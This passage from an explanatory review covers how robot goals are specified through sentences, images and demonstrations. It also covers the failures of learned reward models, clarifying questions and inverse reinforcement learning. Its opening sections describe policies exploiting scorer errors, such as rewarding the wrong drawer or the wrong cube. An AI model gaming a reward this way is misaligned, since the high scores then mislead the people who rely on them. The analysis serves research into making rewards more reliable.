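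A simplified model of training explains why both outcomes grew. If training also penalises departures from the original policy, the best new policy makes each outcome more or less common according to

new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(score / β)

where a smaller β means a stronger pursuit of reward. Suppose, with invented scores, that correct attempts average 0.60, wrong-drawer attempts 0.55 and all other failures 0.20, and that β is 0.4. Starting from the frequencies above, the correct drawer rises to 31% and the wrong drawer to 23%, while the other failures fall from 69% to 46%. The wrong drawer gains even though it scores less than the correct one, because it scores much more than most of the attempts it replaces.

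In a second task, the robot had to stack one of two cubes and could stack the wrong one instead. Luo and colleagues used the original policy's scores to predict in which of three arrangements training would go wrong. Training with Robometer raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they predicted and did not raise it in the other two. A user could run the same check before training, but someone would have to label which attempts involved the wrong object.

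The drawer result also appeared on a real arm. In 120 trials for each condition, the arm moved the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts before the extra training, 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 10.0% after training with the true measure. The researchers removed the effect by redrawing each simulated video with the other drawers back in their original positions before scoring it, so that moving them earned no reward. This fix requires a simulator that can redraw the scene, which a robot practising in a real kitchen doesn't have.

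These results limit what we can conclude from the correlation of 0.83 in Lee and colleagues' simulations. As with CLIP and the kneeling robot, a scorer can be accurate on average and still make an error that the policy learns to exploit during training. One way to reduce this risk is to limit the policy's search for high scores. In one experiment, *Large Reward Models* (2026) scores a fixed set of 60 recorded attempts per task and trains the policy to imitate the best ones. The scorer can still make mistakes, but the policy doesn't keep generating new attempts that exploit them.

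### Is the sentence or the model at fault?

"Open the middle drawer" is clear to a person who can see the cabinet. A model that rewards opening the upper drawer has failed to connect "middle" to the picture correctly. Its reward has become invariant to the drawer's position, which matters for this task.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, isolated this kind of error by changing the wording while keeping the video and the meaning fixed. For example, "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl" received opposite scores for the same video. They tested 2,390 videos with about nine rewordings each, and counted a contradiction if one wording scored 1 or 2 (fail) and another scored 4 or 5 (pass). The table shows how often contradictions occurred when they replaced individual words with synonyms, and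 when they changed a description of an action into a description of its result, or the reverse.

| Model | Synonyms | Action and result exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 16% |
| RoboReward 8B | 3% | 11% |

Accidental changes of meaning cannot explain much of this inconsistency. Three language models had filtered the rewordings, and in a sample of 169 that passed, people objected to only one. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, since the 8-billion and 235-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL both contradicted themselves on 26% of videos when action and result were exchanged. Training on scored robot videos seems to help more, but the test videos came from RoboRewardBench, so the setting was familiar to the RoboReward models.

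Some errors come from information missing from the video, rather than from the sentence or the model's interpretation of it. Liang and colleagues note that their model has no access to contact forces or the stability of a grasp, so it may miss a failing grip until the object visibly slips. A person watching the same video would have the same difficulty.

The benchmarks provide much less evidence about the weaknesses of language itself. Lee and colleagues' automatic checks removed manufactured examples that were ambiguous or inconsistent, and people then discarded any whose score they could not justify from the video. A careful reader can apply most of the remaining instructions with confidence. A model that scored them all correctly could still give the wrong reward for "put the cup near the plate" if whoever wrote it had a particular distance in mind.

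## In what ways is a sentence ambiguous, and are examples less so?

People call an instruction ambiguous in three situations. It may have several meanings, it may have one meaning but leave details open, or it may be clear to any person while the model connects its words to the wrong things in the picture. These problems need different remedies.

The sentence "put the book by the lamp on the shelf" is ambiguous in a room with one lamp on the desk and another on the shelf. It could mean taking the book that lies by the desk lamp and putting it anywhere on the shelf, or putting the book the robot is already holding next to the shelf lamp. The two readings have different target concepts, and the person wants only one. The system can't determine which through longer training or a more accurate scorer, so it should ask.

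"Put the book in an empty slot on the shelf" has only one sensible meaning, but it leaves open which slot the robot should use, which way the spine should face and how far the book may lean. Someone who cares about these details can add them, for example "upright, with the spine facing out".

"Put the book in the leftmost empty slot" is clear about which slot is meant. If the model gives an equally high reward for the slot beside it, it has grounded "leftmost" wrongly, much as the scorers did with the middle drawer. Fixing this requires a better model. Asking the person to clarify would not help, because they have already said what they meant, and extra words may only give the model more to misinterpret.

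When a robot earns a high reward for something the user didn't want, the user may not know whether the sentence was ambiguous or the model scored the scene wrongly. The user can check by showing the sentence and the final scene to another person. If that person agrees that the scene fits the sentence, the sentence needs to be more specific, and if they don't, the error is in the model.

### When does an open detail do harm?

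Leaving a detail unspecified is harmless, and describes the goal correctly, if the person would accept any way the learner settles it. It causes harm only if the person cares about the detail and the learner settles it in a way they would reject. People who ask a robot to shelve a book don't add that the pages should stay dry, but this rarely matters because the robot has no reason to wet them.

Discounting favours the quickest way to earn a reward. Suppose a reinforcement learner receives a reward of 1 for any book in a slot, the discount factor is 0.99, and turning the spine outwards takes ten extra steps. Turning the book first reduces the discounted reward to 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, of its value without the turn, so the policy learns to skip the turn every time. Singh and colleagues' arm chose the nearer slot for a similar reason, which did no harm because either slot was acceptable. It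 would have been a nuisance if the person had been keeping that slot free for another book.

The model that computes the reward can also determine details that the sentence leaves open. If most shelved books in its training pictures show their spines, it may give higher scores to scenes where the spines show. This default would probably suit most people, but another model might have a different one.

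Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often language models fill such gaps correctly. They compiled 20 requirements for each of three writing tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. For instance, a travel adviser should warn about the weather. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements but 22.9% for conditional ones, which apply in special cases that a model can't easily predict.

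These defaults also changed when models were updated. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write skimmable text when the prompt didn't include this requirement. Across model updates, large drops were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

Stating every requirement did not solve the problem. As prompts included more requirements, the models met a smaller share of them, and accuracy fell by up to 19%. Yang and colleagues found that methods that used feedback on each requirement to improve the prompt raised accuracy by 4.8% on average over the alternatives. Choosing which requirements to state could also shorten the prompt by 43%. These results concern written answers, but they suggest that a user specifying a reward could try the sentence on a few stored images and add words only for the details that the scorer gets wrong.

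### What words express well and badly

Negation, as in "without touching the vase", is easy to express in words but hard to show in a picture. If someone doesn't want the book next to the cookbook, a photograph of the two apart doesn't show that the separation was deliberate.

Conditions are also hard to show in pictures. "If the shelf is full, leave the book on the desk" links an outcome to a starting situation, while a photograph of a book on a desk shows only the outcome. To convey the rule in pictures, the person would need before-and-after pairs for both full and half-empty shelves, and the learner would still have to work out that where the book goes depends on whether the shelf is full.

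A sentence can also state a relation without fixing anything else. "To the left of the dictionary" remains correct when someone moves the dictionary to another shelf, while a photograph shows both books in particular places. A sentence can also state explicitly that something may vary, as in "any free slot", while a set of goal images can only suggest it.

A model doesn't automatically have these advantages of the language. CLIP could recognise the objects named in a sentence about two pucks, but it was poor at judging how they were arranged.

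Words are much worse at specifying exact geometry. "Lean it slightly against the dictionary" could mean 5 degrees or 20. The person could write "12 degrees, 3 centimetres from the edge", but they would first have to measure, and a scorer would have to recover the same measurements from the camera image. A photograph shows the angle without anyone having to state it. There is hardly any practical way to describe the folds of a draped cloth in words.

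Motion is even harder to describe in a sentence. A seven-joint arm recorded 30 times a second produces 1,050 joint angles in five seconds, and "slide it in gently" specifies almost none of them. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) point out in *Show or tell?* that teachers of music, dance, cooking, sport and medical procedures still rely heavily on demonstration, although these fields have large specialised vocabularies.

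### Teaching a rule by chat or by example

Sumers and colleagues also directly compared telling with showing. In their first experiment, 416 people completed an online game in pairs, each with a teacher and a learner. The screen showed 20 objects in four clusters. Each object was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. Each of these eight kinds was worth plus or minus one point, and only the teacher could see the values. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to collect objects. The teacher then either sent chat messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. Afterwards, the learner had to give the value of each kind.

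The researchers varied the complexity of the rule that determined the values. They measured it by Boolean complexity, which is roughly the number of times a feature appears in the shortest statement of the rule. The simplest rules, such as "blue is good", used one feature and had a complexity of 1. An intermediate rule, with a complexity of 4, might give a point for solid pink and hollow blue objects, so neither colour nor fill alone was enough to determine an object's value. The hardest rules had a complexity of 6.

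Learners did better with language overall, and the advantage grew as the rules became more complex. The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model imply that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the simplest rules, 2.3 times for the intermediate ones and 3.6 times for the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one, although the evidence for this was weaker. For example, someone whose teacher collected mostly triangles might conclude that all triangles were good and nothing else was.

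The second experiment, which 568 people completed, tested why language did better. Half of the teachers now saw only where the good and bad objects were, not their shapes, colours or fills. They could still write "the top two on the left are bad", but they couldn't state the rule.

This badly hurt teaching by language but barely affected teaching by demonstration. With the simplest rules, learners in every group still worked out the values. With intermediate rules, only learners whose teachers could name the features did well. Even when the rule was simple, pairs whose teachers wrote without seeing the features earned fewer points over the whole game than pairs who used demonstration.

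Demonstration still worked because teachers didn't need the features. In 75% of demonstrations, they did the task well, collecting the highest possible score, rather than choosing examples that would reveal the rule. Teachers found this easy but their learners found it hard, so demonstration shifted the effort to the learners. An earlier study with a similar name, *Show or Tell?* (2020), describes demonstration as robust but nonspecific. It also found that precise language could leave gaps. Many teachers who used chat named the most valuable objects immediately but said only later, or never, that triangles were worthless.

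The results fit what happens with rewards. Language works when both sides share the words and can apply them to the scene. In the experiment, the teacher lacked the features, while with a robot, the model is more often the side that can't recognise them. In both cases, the two sides share no features for the sentence to refer to. The comparison is limited because the learners were people and the rules combined colour, shape and fill, which words describe very well. The learners also couldn't reply to ask what an unclear message meant.

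### Instructions and examples for language models

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, gave people and language models the same ambiguous tasks. Their benchmark, AmbiBench, uses sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. The task is to label each sentence X or Y according to one of its two features. The benchmark has six features, arranged in three pairs.

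In the first test, every prompt contained two labelled sentences and a third to classify. The labelled sentences differed in two features at once. For example, if one had an animal outdoors, the other had a person indoors, so the examples couldn't show which feature determined the label. A clear instruction named the feature, as in "Output 'X' if the sentence contains an animal and 'Y' otherwise". An unclear one replaced the feature with the words "category withheld".

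With the unclear instruction, people and many of the models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The exception was negation, where people were always right, perhaps because a "not" in one of two sentences is easy to notice. With the clear instruction, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks, and two of OpenAI's models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. The other models did fairly badly, including one with 175 billion parameters that was trained without human feedback. So for people and the two OpenAI models, one clear sentence resolved an ambiguity that two examples had left.

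The second test withheld the category and gave up to 20 labelled sentences, in which the two features varied independently. Each sentence after the first halves the chance that both features still fit the labels, as with photographs of a randomly varying scene. That chance falls to about 6% after five sentences and 0.2% after ten, and from then on an ideal learner would make almost no mistakes.

None of the models came near this ideal. Neither did the 96 people, and text-davinci-002 outperformed them, though Tamkin and colleagues warn that the participants may have been tired or distracted. Still, the result shows that a learner can fail to identify the goal even when the examples rule out every wrong interpretation. Varied examples are necessary for learning the goal this way, but not sufficient.

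Training on ambiguous prompts helped. After the researchers trained the 175-billion-parameter model on just 272 of them, drawn from four of the tasks, it matched text-davinci-002 on the two tasks left out of training. Training on similar prompts in which only one feature varied brought no improvement. All of these models are now very old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) still draws the distinction behind the test, separating sets of examples that fit several rules from sets that identify one.

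A more practical case from the same paper shows how easily examples can mislead. The researchers asked text-davinci-002 to write commands that create online storage for named people. The prompt contained two examples, and by chance both had Japanese names and a data centre in Japan. For other names, the model sometimes chose a different location, and it did so far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example that paired a name of another origin with the Japanese location almost stopped the model from changing the location for other names of that origin. The sentence "always use the data centre in Japan" would have covered every origin.

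### Noticing the problem and asking

Most research on clarifying questions is about which object a person means. "Give me the mug" has one grammatical meaning, but if there are three mugs on the table, it could refer to any of them, and the speaker probably has one in mind. A system has to notice this ambiguity before it can ask about it. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models without specific guidance tend to overestimate their ability to ground vague commands, and that asking questions made the results more consistent.

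One way to detect ambiguity is to examine a vision-language model's attention weights, which link each word of the instruction to parts of the image. If the instruction is "pick up the apple" and there are several apples, the weights spread over all of them. *CLUE* (2026) trains a small network to recognise this pattern and classify the instruction as ambiguous in that scene. Another way is to compare the robot's possible behaviours. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a model scores how likely each one is to match the instruction, and a further prompt generates a question that lists the options.

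Sometimes the robot should look again before it asks a question. If the person asks for the decaffeinated coffee and the labels face the wall, the instruction is clear, but the image doesn't show which coffee is decaffeinated. The robot in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) moves to get a better view, and asks only if it has seen enough and still can't tell what the person intends.

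A system that asked about every instruction would never miss an ambiguous one, but it would be tiresome to use. *CLEAT* (2026) therefore reports both how often its text-based agent asked about vague instructions (85.6%) and how often it was right about whether to ask, across vague and clear instructions (83.95%). Methods that asked at similar rates could differ a lot on the second measure.

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trains a simulated household robot to fetch a particular object when the instruction fits several. The robot has to explore the home, find the candidates and ask yes-or-no questions such as "Is it the red cup?". A language model, which knows the target, answers in place of the user. The table gives success rates in homes that the robot had not seen. The last column is for tasks that also needed more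 questions than the training tasks did.

| System | New homes | New homes, harder ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, using camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% |
| Small model that imitates successful examples | 48.2% | 34.1% |
| The same small model, trained by reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o, with a written description of what it has explored | 61.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o, with a written description of the whole home | 96.2% | 94.7% |

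In the last two rows, GPT-4o also received worked examples. With a complete and accurate description of the home, it almost always found the right object. When it had to explore, its success fell by at least a third, even though the descriptions contained no visual errors. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the alternatives, which the robot must do before it can ask a useful question.

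Training also had to reward the robot for asking useful questions. When the robot earned a reward only for success, it never succeeded. Additional rewards for steps such as reaching the right object raised its success rate to 34.9% in new homes, and rewards for useful questions raised it to 89.8%. It still asked roughly 2.6 times as many questions as necessary. The simulated user never objected to the extra questions and always gave a definite answer.

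Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask-to-Clarify*, gave a real robot arm instructions such as "put the fruit on the plate" with an apple, a peach and an orange available. They ran 20 trials of each of 11 tasks. A small vision-language model first asked questions until it could write a clear instruction, and a separate network then moved the arm. The model could refuse if the object wasn't there. The system succeeded in 82.7% of trials, about as often as when it received the clear instruction from the start.

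Lin and colleagues did not test a robot that received the ambiguous instruction but couldn't ask, so the benefit of asking can only be roughly estimated. Nine of the tasks had three possible targets and two had two, so a random guess would be right 36% of the time. A robot that guessed, but moved objects equally well, would succeed in about 30% of trials. Asking seems to account for most of the difference. But the training dialogues used images from the same tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would detect ambiguity in an unfamiliar kitchen.

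Real users may also give poor answers. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, argue that a question that separates the candidates efficiently can still be hard to answer, and that wrong or uncertain answers lead to more questions. Their system therefore also accounts for how easily people can judge an attribute. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask relevant questions that users could answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

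The system can also state its assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) counts this separately from asking and from failing to notice the ambiguity. Stating the assumption would suit a reward computed from a sentence. Before training starts, the system could report that it will reward a book in any slot, facing either way, and the person could correct it then instead of after thousands of attempts.

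Some details become apparent only during training. Few people would think to mention the spine until they saw a shelf of books with their spines to the wall. For such details, asking the user about an image of what the robot has just done, as VICE-RAQ does, is likely to be more useful than asking about the sentence.

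## What does a demonstration reveal, and what does it leave open?

A demonstration supplies much of the information that a goal image leaves out. A photograph of a folded shirt shows little more than the top layer of cloth. It doesn't show which sleeve the person folded first or where they held the fabric, and a robot needs both details to fold the next shirt. A photograph of a full glass doesn't show whether someone filled it carefully from a jug or dunked it in a bucket. In tasks that depend on contact, such as scrubbing a pan, a photograph of the result doesn't show how hard to press. A filmed demonstration shows the order of the folds and the angle of the jug, and if the person steers the robot's own arm, the recording can include readings from force sensors in its wrist.

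The recording also contains the person's habits, such as always holding the shirt by the collar. A reward for resembling the recording, such as the one RoboCLIP computes from a single video, can reward these habits too. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward the person was pursuing, so that the robot can pursue it in its own way, even when the scene changes.

### From behaviour to reward

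If the learner assumed a perfect demonstrator, one clumsy movement would rule out the right reward. The maximum-entropy model assumes that people choose better trajectories more often, without always choosing the best. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the full sequence of states and actions, and R(τ) its total reward. When every action has a predictable result, the model is

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A route worth 6 is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely as a route worth 4. If actions have random results, the formula also includes the probabilities of those results.

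The learner looks for the reward that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. Suppose R is a weighted sum of counts, such as the number of steps a robot takes and the number of times it crosses a rug. The slope of the average log-probability with respect to each weight is then

average count in the recordings − average count the model predicts

If the current reward predicts that people will cross the rug in 11% of walks, but they never cross it in the recordings, the slope is negative, so training lowers the weight for crossing the rug. The weights stop changing once the predicted counts match the recorded ones.

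### GAIL and AIRL

A robot arm has too many possible trajectories to calculate Z directly. Adversarial methods avoid this calculation by comparing the recordings with the robot's own attempts. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a discriminator learns to tell the person's states from the robot's, and the policy trains on a reward that rises with the probability the discriminator assigns to a state having come from the person. VICE does much the same with images of successful outcomes instead of whole recordings.

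GAIL's discriminator becomes uninformative once the robot imitates the person well, so GAIL produces a policy but no reward that could retrain the robot in another room. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) avoids this by using VICE's discriminator formula, though the score it learns may still differ from the person's reward.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out all the rewards that would make an observed policy optimal. A constant reward always qualifies, because it makes every policy equally good. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Ng and Russell then picked the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This selects one reward but adds no evidence about what the person wanted.

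Under a constant reward, the maximum-entropy model predicts aimless behaviour, so purposeful demonstrations rule that reward out. They can't rule out potential shaping, which assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Each move into a state adds its potential and the next move subtracts it, so over a whole trajectory only −Φ of the starting state remains, if the task never ends or ends in a state whose potential is 0. The total reward for every route from that start therefore changes by the same amount. This is why the progress reward for lifting a peg could guide the robot without changing its goal. It also means that a learner trying to infer the goal will find infinitely many rewards that fit the same behaviour.

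Cao and colleagues calculate how much of the reward remains unknown even when the learner knows a maximum-entropy policy perfectly. A room of 15 tiles with four movement commands has 60 rewards, one for each command on each tile. The policy gives four probabilities per tile, but these add up to 1, so only three per tile, or 45 in total, are independent. The 15 missing numbers are the long-term values of the tiles, because behaviour reveals only the combined value of what an action earns now and what it leads to later.

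A perfect demonstrator reveals even less, according to Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Perfect behaviour shows only which action is best. Someone who sometimes makes mistakes also reveals how much better that action is, because serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. But this works only if the mistakes follow the formula the learner assumes, and the researchers note that human demonstrations rarely follow it exactly.

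Skalse and colleagues also show that, with unlimited data, this ambiguity is harmless if the robot will work in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations, because any reward that fits the demonstrations then leads to behaviour that is optimal under the true reward. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes.

### A rug in the way

Suppose a room has three rows of five tiles. A robot starts at the left end of the middle row and has to reach the right end. The plain reward subtracts 1 for each step and adds 10 for reaching the goal. The rug-averse reward also subtracts 5 for each step onto a rug. The rug covers one tile, either in the middle of the top row (beside the direct path) or in the middle of the room (on the path). The table gives the undiscounted total reward for three routes.

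| Route | Rug beside the path, plain | Rug beside the path, rug-averse | Rug on the path, plain | Rug on the path, rug-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, 4 steps | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Along the top row, 6 steps | 4 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Along the bottom row, 6 steps | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When the rug is beside the path, the straight route is best under both the plain reward and the rug-averse one. A perfect demonstrator would take it every time, so even a thousand recordings could not show whether they minded the rug. When the rug is on the path, a robot with the plain reward crosses it, while one with the rug-averse reward goes around.

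Under the maximum-entropy model, a straight walk can be slight evidence for the rug-averse reward even when the rug is beside the path. If these three routes were the only ones, a person would walk straight 79% of the time under the plain reward and 88% under the rug-averse reward, because taking the top row is a much worse mistake under the latter. Each straight walk therefore favours the rug-averse reward by 1.12 to 1. When the rug is on the path, a single walk around it favours the rug-averse reward by 4.6 to 1, about as much as 14 straight walks in the other layout. A walk across it favours the plain reward by 32 to 1.

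The person can therefore provide much more information by moving the rug than by repeating the walk. But the learner's job is easy in this example because it considers only two rewards, and both already treat the rug as a possible reason for the detour. A learner working from pixels might instead penalize the top row, or a shadow near the rug.

### What a second layout settles

Changing where the robot can move can reveal other errors. Suppose the learner adds 2 to the plain reward for each "right" command and subtracts 2 for each "left", except against the outer walls, where the commands do nothing. Every route to the goal contains four more rights than lefts, so each total rises by 8 and the best route stays the same. Then someone puts a box on the middle tile. Each time the robot tries to move right into the box, it gets 2 for the command and loses 1 for the step, so it gains 1 without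 moving and has no reason to go around. A demonstration of a person walking around the box would rule out this reward.

Cao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If two people act on the same reward in environments that differ enough, their policies together determine that reward up to an added constant. The environments can differ in how actions move things or in the discount rate. The result assumes complete knowledge of both policies, which a few recordings don't provide. A second environment that is nearly the same as the first, such as one with the box shifted by a centimetre, would add very little information, and small errors in the estimated policies can then cause large errors in the reward.

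The remaining constant is harmless only in a task that never ends early. In the rug example, adding 2 to the reward for every step would make each step worth +1, and the robot could earn more by wandering than by reaching the goal.

The result also assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward can also depend on the next state, a reward learned in one environment can be almost arbitrary wherever actions have different effects in another. For example, demonstrations on a dry floor never show the robot sliding into a wall, so they give no evidence of how bad that would be on a wet floor. Any value the learned reward assigns to such a collision comes from the learning algorithm's own tendencies.

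The version of AIRL designed for transfer to new environments makes a more restrictive assumption, that the reward depends on the state alone. A single environment may then be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, though Cao and colleagues say that the original AIRL paper's condition for this is imprecise and give a corrected one. One environment is not enough if, for example, the tiles are coloured like a chessboard and the robot must move at every step, so that it always alternates between black and white. Adding c to every black tile and subtracting c/γ from every white one then changes the total discounted reward of every endless route from a given start by the same amount, so no behaviour can reveal the difference. If the robot can also wait in place, it no longer has to alternate, and its behaviour determines the reward up to a constant.

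### The brake light

These proofs assume that the learner is given the features that describe a state. A learner working from camera images has to learn those features, and it can learn one that merely coincided with the person's actions.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by predicting a person's actions from images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded actions very well. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The same network drives well if it is trained with the dashboard hidden. The paper calls the error causal misidentification, though most later papers call it causal confusion.

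Researchers trained policies with and without the demonstrator's previous action as an input, in two control tasks and three video games. The policies that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those that didn't, or never did as well. In Pong, the added input made the policy better at predicting actions in recordings it hadn't trained on, but worse at playing. The researchers also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded actions better than one that didn't, but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied a lot. In both Pong and the driving experiment, a test on stored recordings would have selected the worse policy.

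As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any subset of the input features, then try out subsets to find which work. In the two control tasks, this restored most of the lost performance after tens of trial episodes. But each episode needs a score, and people usually rely on demonstrations because they don't have one. The researchers also tried asking the demonstrator what to do in selected states, which helped in the control tasks but not in the video games.

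*GABRIL* (2025) reports that the problem is still common, and uses a record of the demonstrator's gaze to direct the learner's attention. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting conditions to identify misleading features, then hides them from the policy, without asking the demonstrator further questions. It was tested on two simple simulated tasks.

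### Two blocks that didn't matter

De Haan and colleagues mostly studied policies that copy actions. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem in rewards learned by GAIL. A simulated arm had to lift a red block, and the discriminator learned from camera images and sensor readings in 100 human demonstrations. The researchers then added a blue block and a green block, both irrelevant to the task.

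The discriminator could distinguish the recordings from the robot's attempts perfectly by memorising the 100 starting positions of the blocks. The arm couldn't choose these positions, so nothing it did could earn the reward that the discriminator gave to recordings. The arm's best score averaged about 165 out of 200 without the extra blocks and about 30 with them. The discriminator also classed most of 25 new human demonstrations as the robot's attempts.

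The problem gets worse as the robot improves. At first, a lifted block is a good sign that a picture came from a person. Once the robot can lift the block too, the discriminator can only use irrelevant differences to tell the pictures apart. Copying the person's actions directly, without a discriminator, worked about as well with the extra blocks as without them.

Żołna and colleagues argue that general methods for preventing memorisation could not solve this, because the discriminator must detect where the red block is and could use the same ability to locate the others. Instead, they compared the first ten frames of the recordings with the first ten frames of the robot's attempts. Little has happened by then, so any difference between the two sets should be irrelevant to the task. Their method, TRAIL, penalises the discriminator for telling these frames apart. It scored about 180 with the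 extra blocks.

TRAIL still relied on random changes to the training images, such as cropping and adjusting brightness. Without them, its score fell to about 10. TRAIL also handles only differences visible at the start, so if the shadow of a demonstrator's hand appeared halfway through, it could still mislead the discriminator.

In another experiment, the researchers started each practice episode with block positions taken from one of the recordings. The positions no longer distinguished the person from the robot, and GAIL did much better. A user could similarly let the robot practise in the rooms where they recorded the demonstrations. The room would then no longer distinguish the demonstrator from the robot, but the recordings still wouldn't show which of the room's features matter in another room.

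### Thirty-two rooms

The most direct remedy is to record demonstrations in more places. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that a cloned policy's performance on new objects and in new environments followed an approximate power law in the number of training objects or environments, so each doubling brought a similar proportional improvement. Adding variety helped far more than adding demonstrations of the same object in the same place.

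A policy trained on 1,600 demonstrations of one task, 50 in each of 32 environments and with a different object in each environment, succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new environments. This is strong evidence that varied demonstrations can produce a policy that generalises, but the experiment didn't test a reward learned from the same recordings. As with goal images, a random selection of rooms can also miss a rare variant, such as a glass worktop.

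### Showing rather than doing

The calculations so far assume the demonstrator is just trying to do the task. A teacher can instead choose demonstrations that rule out likely misunderstandings. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of teaching the idea of an even number. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both contain only even numbers, but the first suggests the idea is "the number 2".

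Their model begins with an observer who sees a trajectory τ and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible reward R. A teacher who knows that the true reward is R then chooses a trajectory with probability

P(τ | R) ∝ P(R | τ)^α

where a higher α means that the teacher tries harder to be clear. A trajectory can score well even if it takes longer than necessary, provided that it makes the right reward more obvious.

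The researchers tested this with 60 people on a grid with three possible goals. Some people had to reach a goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. For a goal in the upper right corner, walking right first would look like heading for the goal in the lower right corner, so going up first was clearer. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people showing a partner the goal took the clearer route in an average of 1.8 out of three trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for people who only had to reach it.

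In a second experiment, another 60 people moved across orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points, while white tiles were always safe. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes to the goal, while those demonstrating it detoured over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and sometimes went back and forth between two safe colours. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned the rewards better from the demonstrations than from the efficient routes, even though it modelled people as just doing the task.

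The same approach works in the room with the rug. With the rug left beside the path, someone who doesn't mind it can deliberately walk along the top row to show this. The detour takes two extra steps but favours the plain reward over the rug-averse one by about 133 to 1. However, a learner that assumes the person is just doing the task may take the detour too literally. If it also considers a reward that gives 5 for stepping on the rug, the same walk favours that reward over the plain one by about 9 to 1, and the learner would conclude that the person likes walking on the rug. The rules of Ho and colleagues' game excluded this mistake because no coloured tile was worth more than a white one.

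People also don't always teach this way, and the teachers in Sumers and colleagues' game usually just did the task well.

Informative demonstrations do not reliably prevent causal confusion. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study in which learners inferred rewards from comparisons between trajectories in three robot tasks. Demonstrations meant to teach made learning more efficient, but every way of collecting the data still led to causal confusion. A teacher can only clear up a misunderstanding that they anticipate. *CIVIL* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a person teaches a robot to make coffee with the cup always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and a teacher who pays no attention to the bowl has no reason to move it.

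## What does each specification cost the person who gives it?

Specifying a goal by sentence takes four kinds of work. Writing or saying the sentence, such as "put the book in an empty slot on the shelf", takes a few seconds. Making the goal hold in another kind of scene, such as a dim room or a different shelf, can take more work, and so can checking that the system has understood. The fourth is training the model that connects the words to the picture. The user has rarely done this work, and the amount stays the same however many goals people give.

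### Adding a goal

People can write a goal without seeing the robot. For *λ* (2024), a benchmark of household tasks, 41 people recruited online wrote 521 commands, about 13 each. The researchers then had to steer a simulated robot through all 521 with a keyboard and replay every recording to check it.

Finding a wording that works can take longer than writing the first one. That time may be wasted if the problem is in the model, as Rocamonde and colleagues found with two of their humanoid poses.

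A photograph of the finished task is easy to take, but Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) argue in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* that getting one from the robot's own scene often requires a person to do the task first, which defeats the purpose of having a robot. This objection is strongest for a task that comes up only once. Someone who wants the table laid every evening can lay it once for the camera and still save a lot of work.

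Cui and colleagues tried substitutes that take less effort to supply, including sketches and pictures from the internet. A user could supply one picture of a closed microwave and one of an open microwave, and the system would look for a similar change in the robot's camera images. In a simulated kitchen, internet pictures and drawings gave somewhat less accurate results than images from the robot's own scene.

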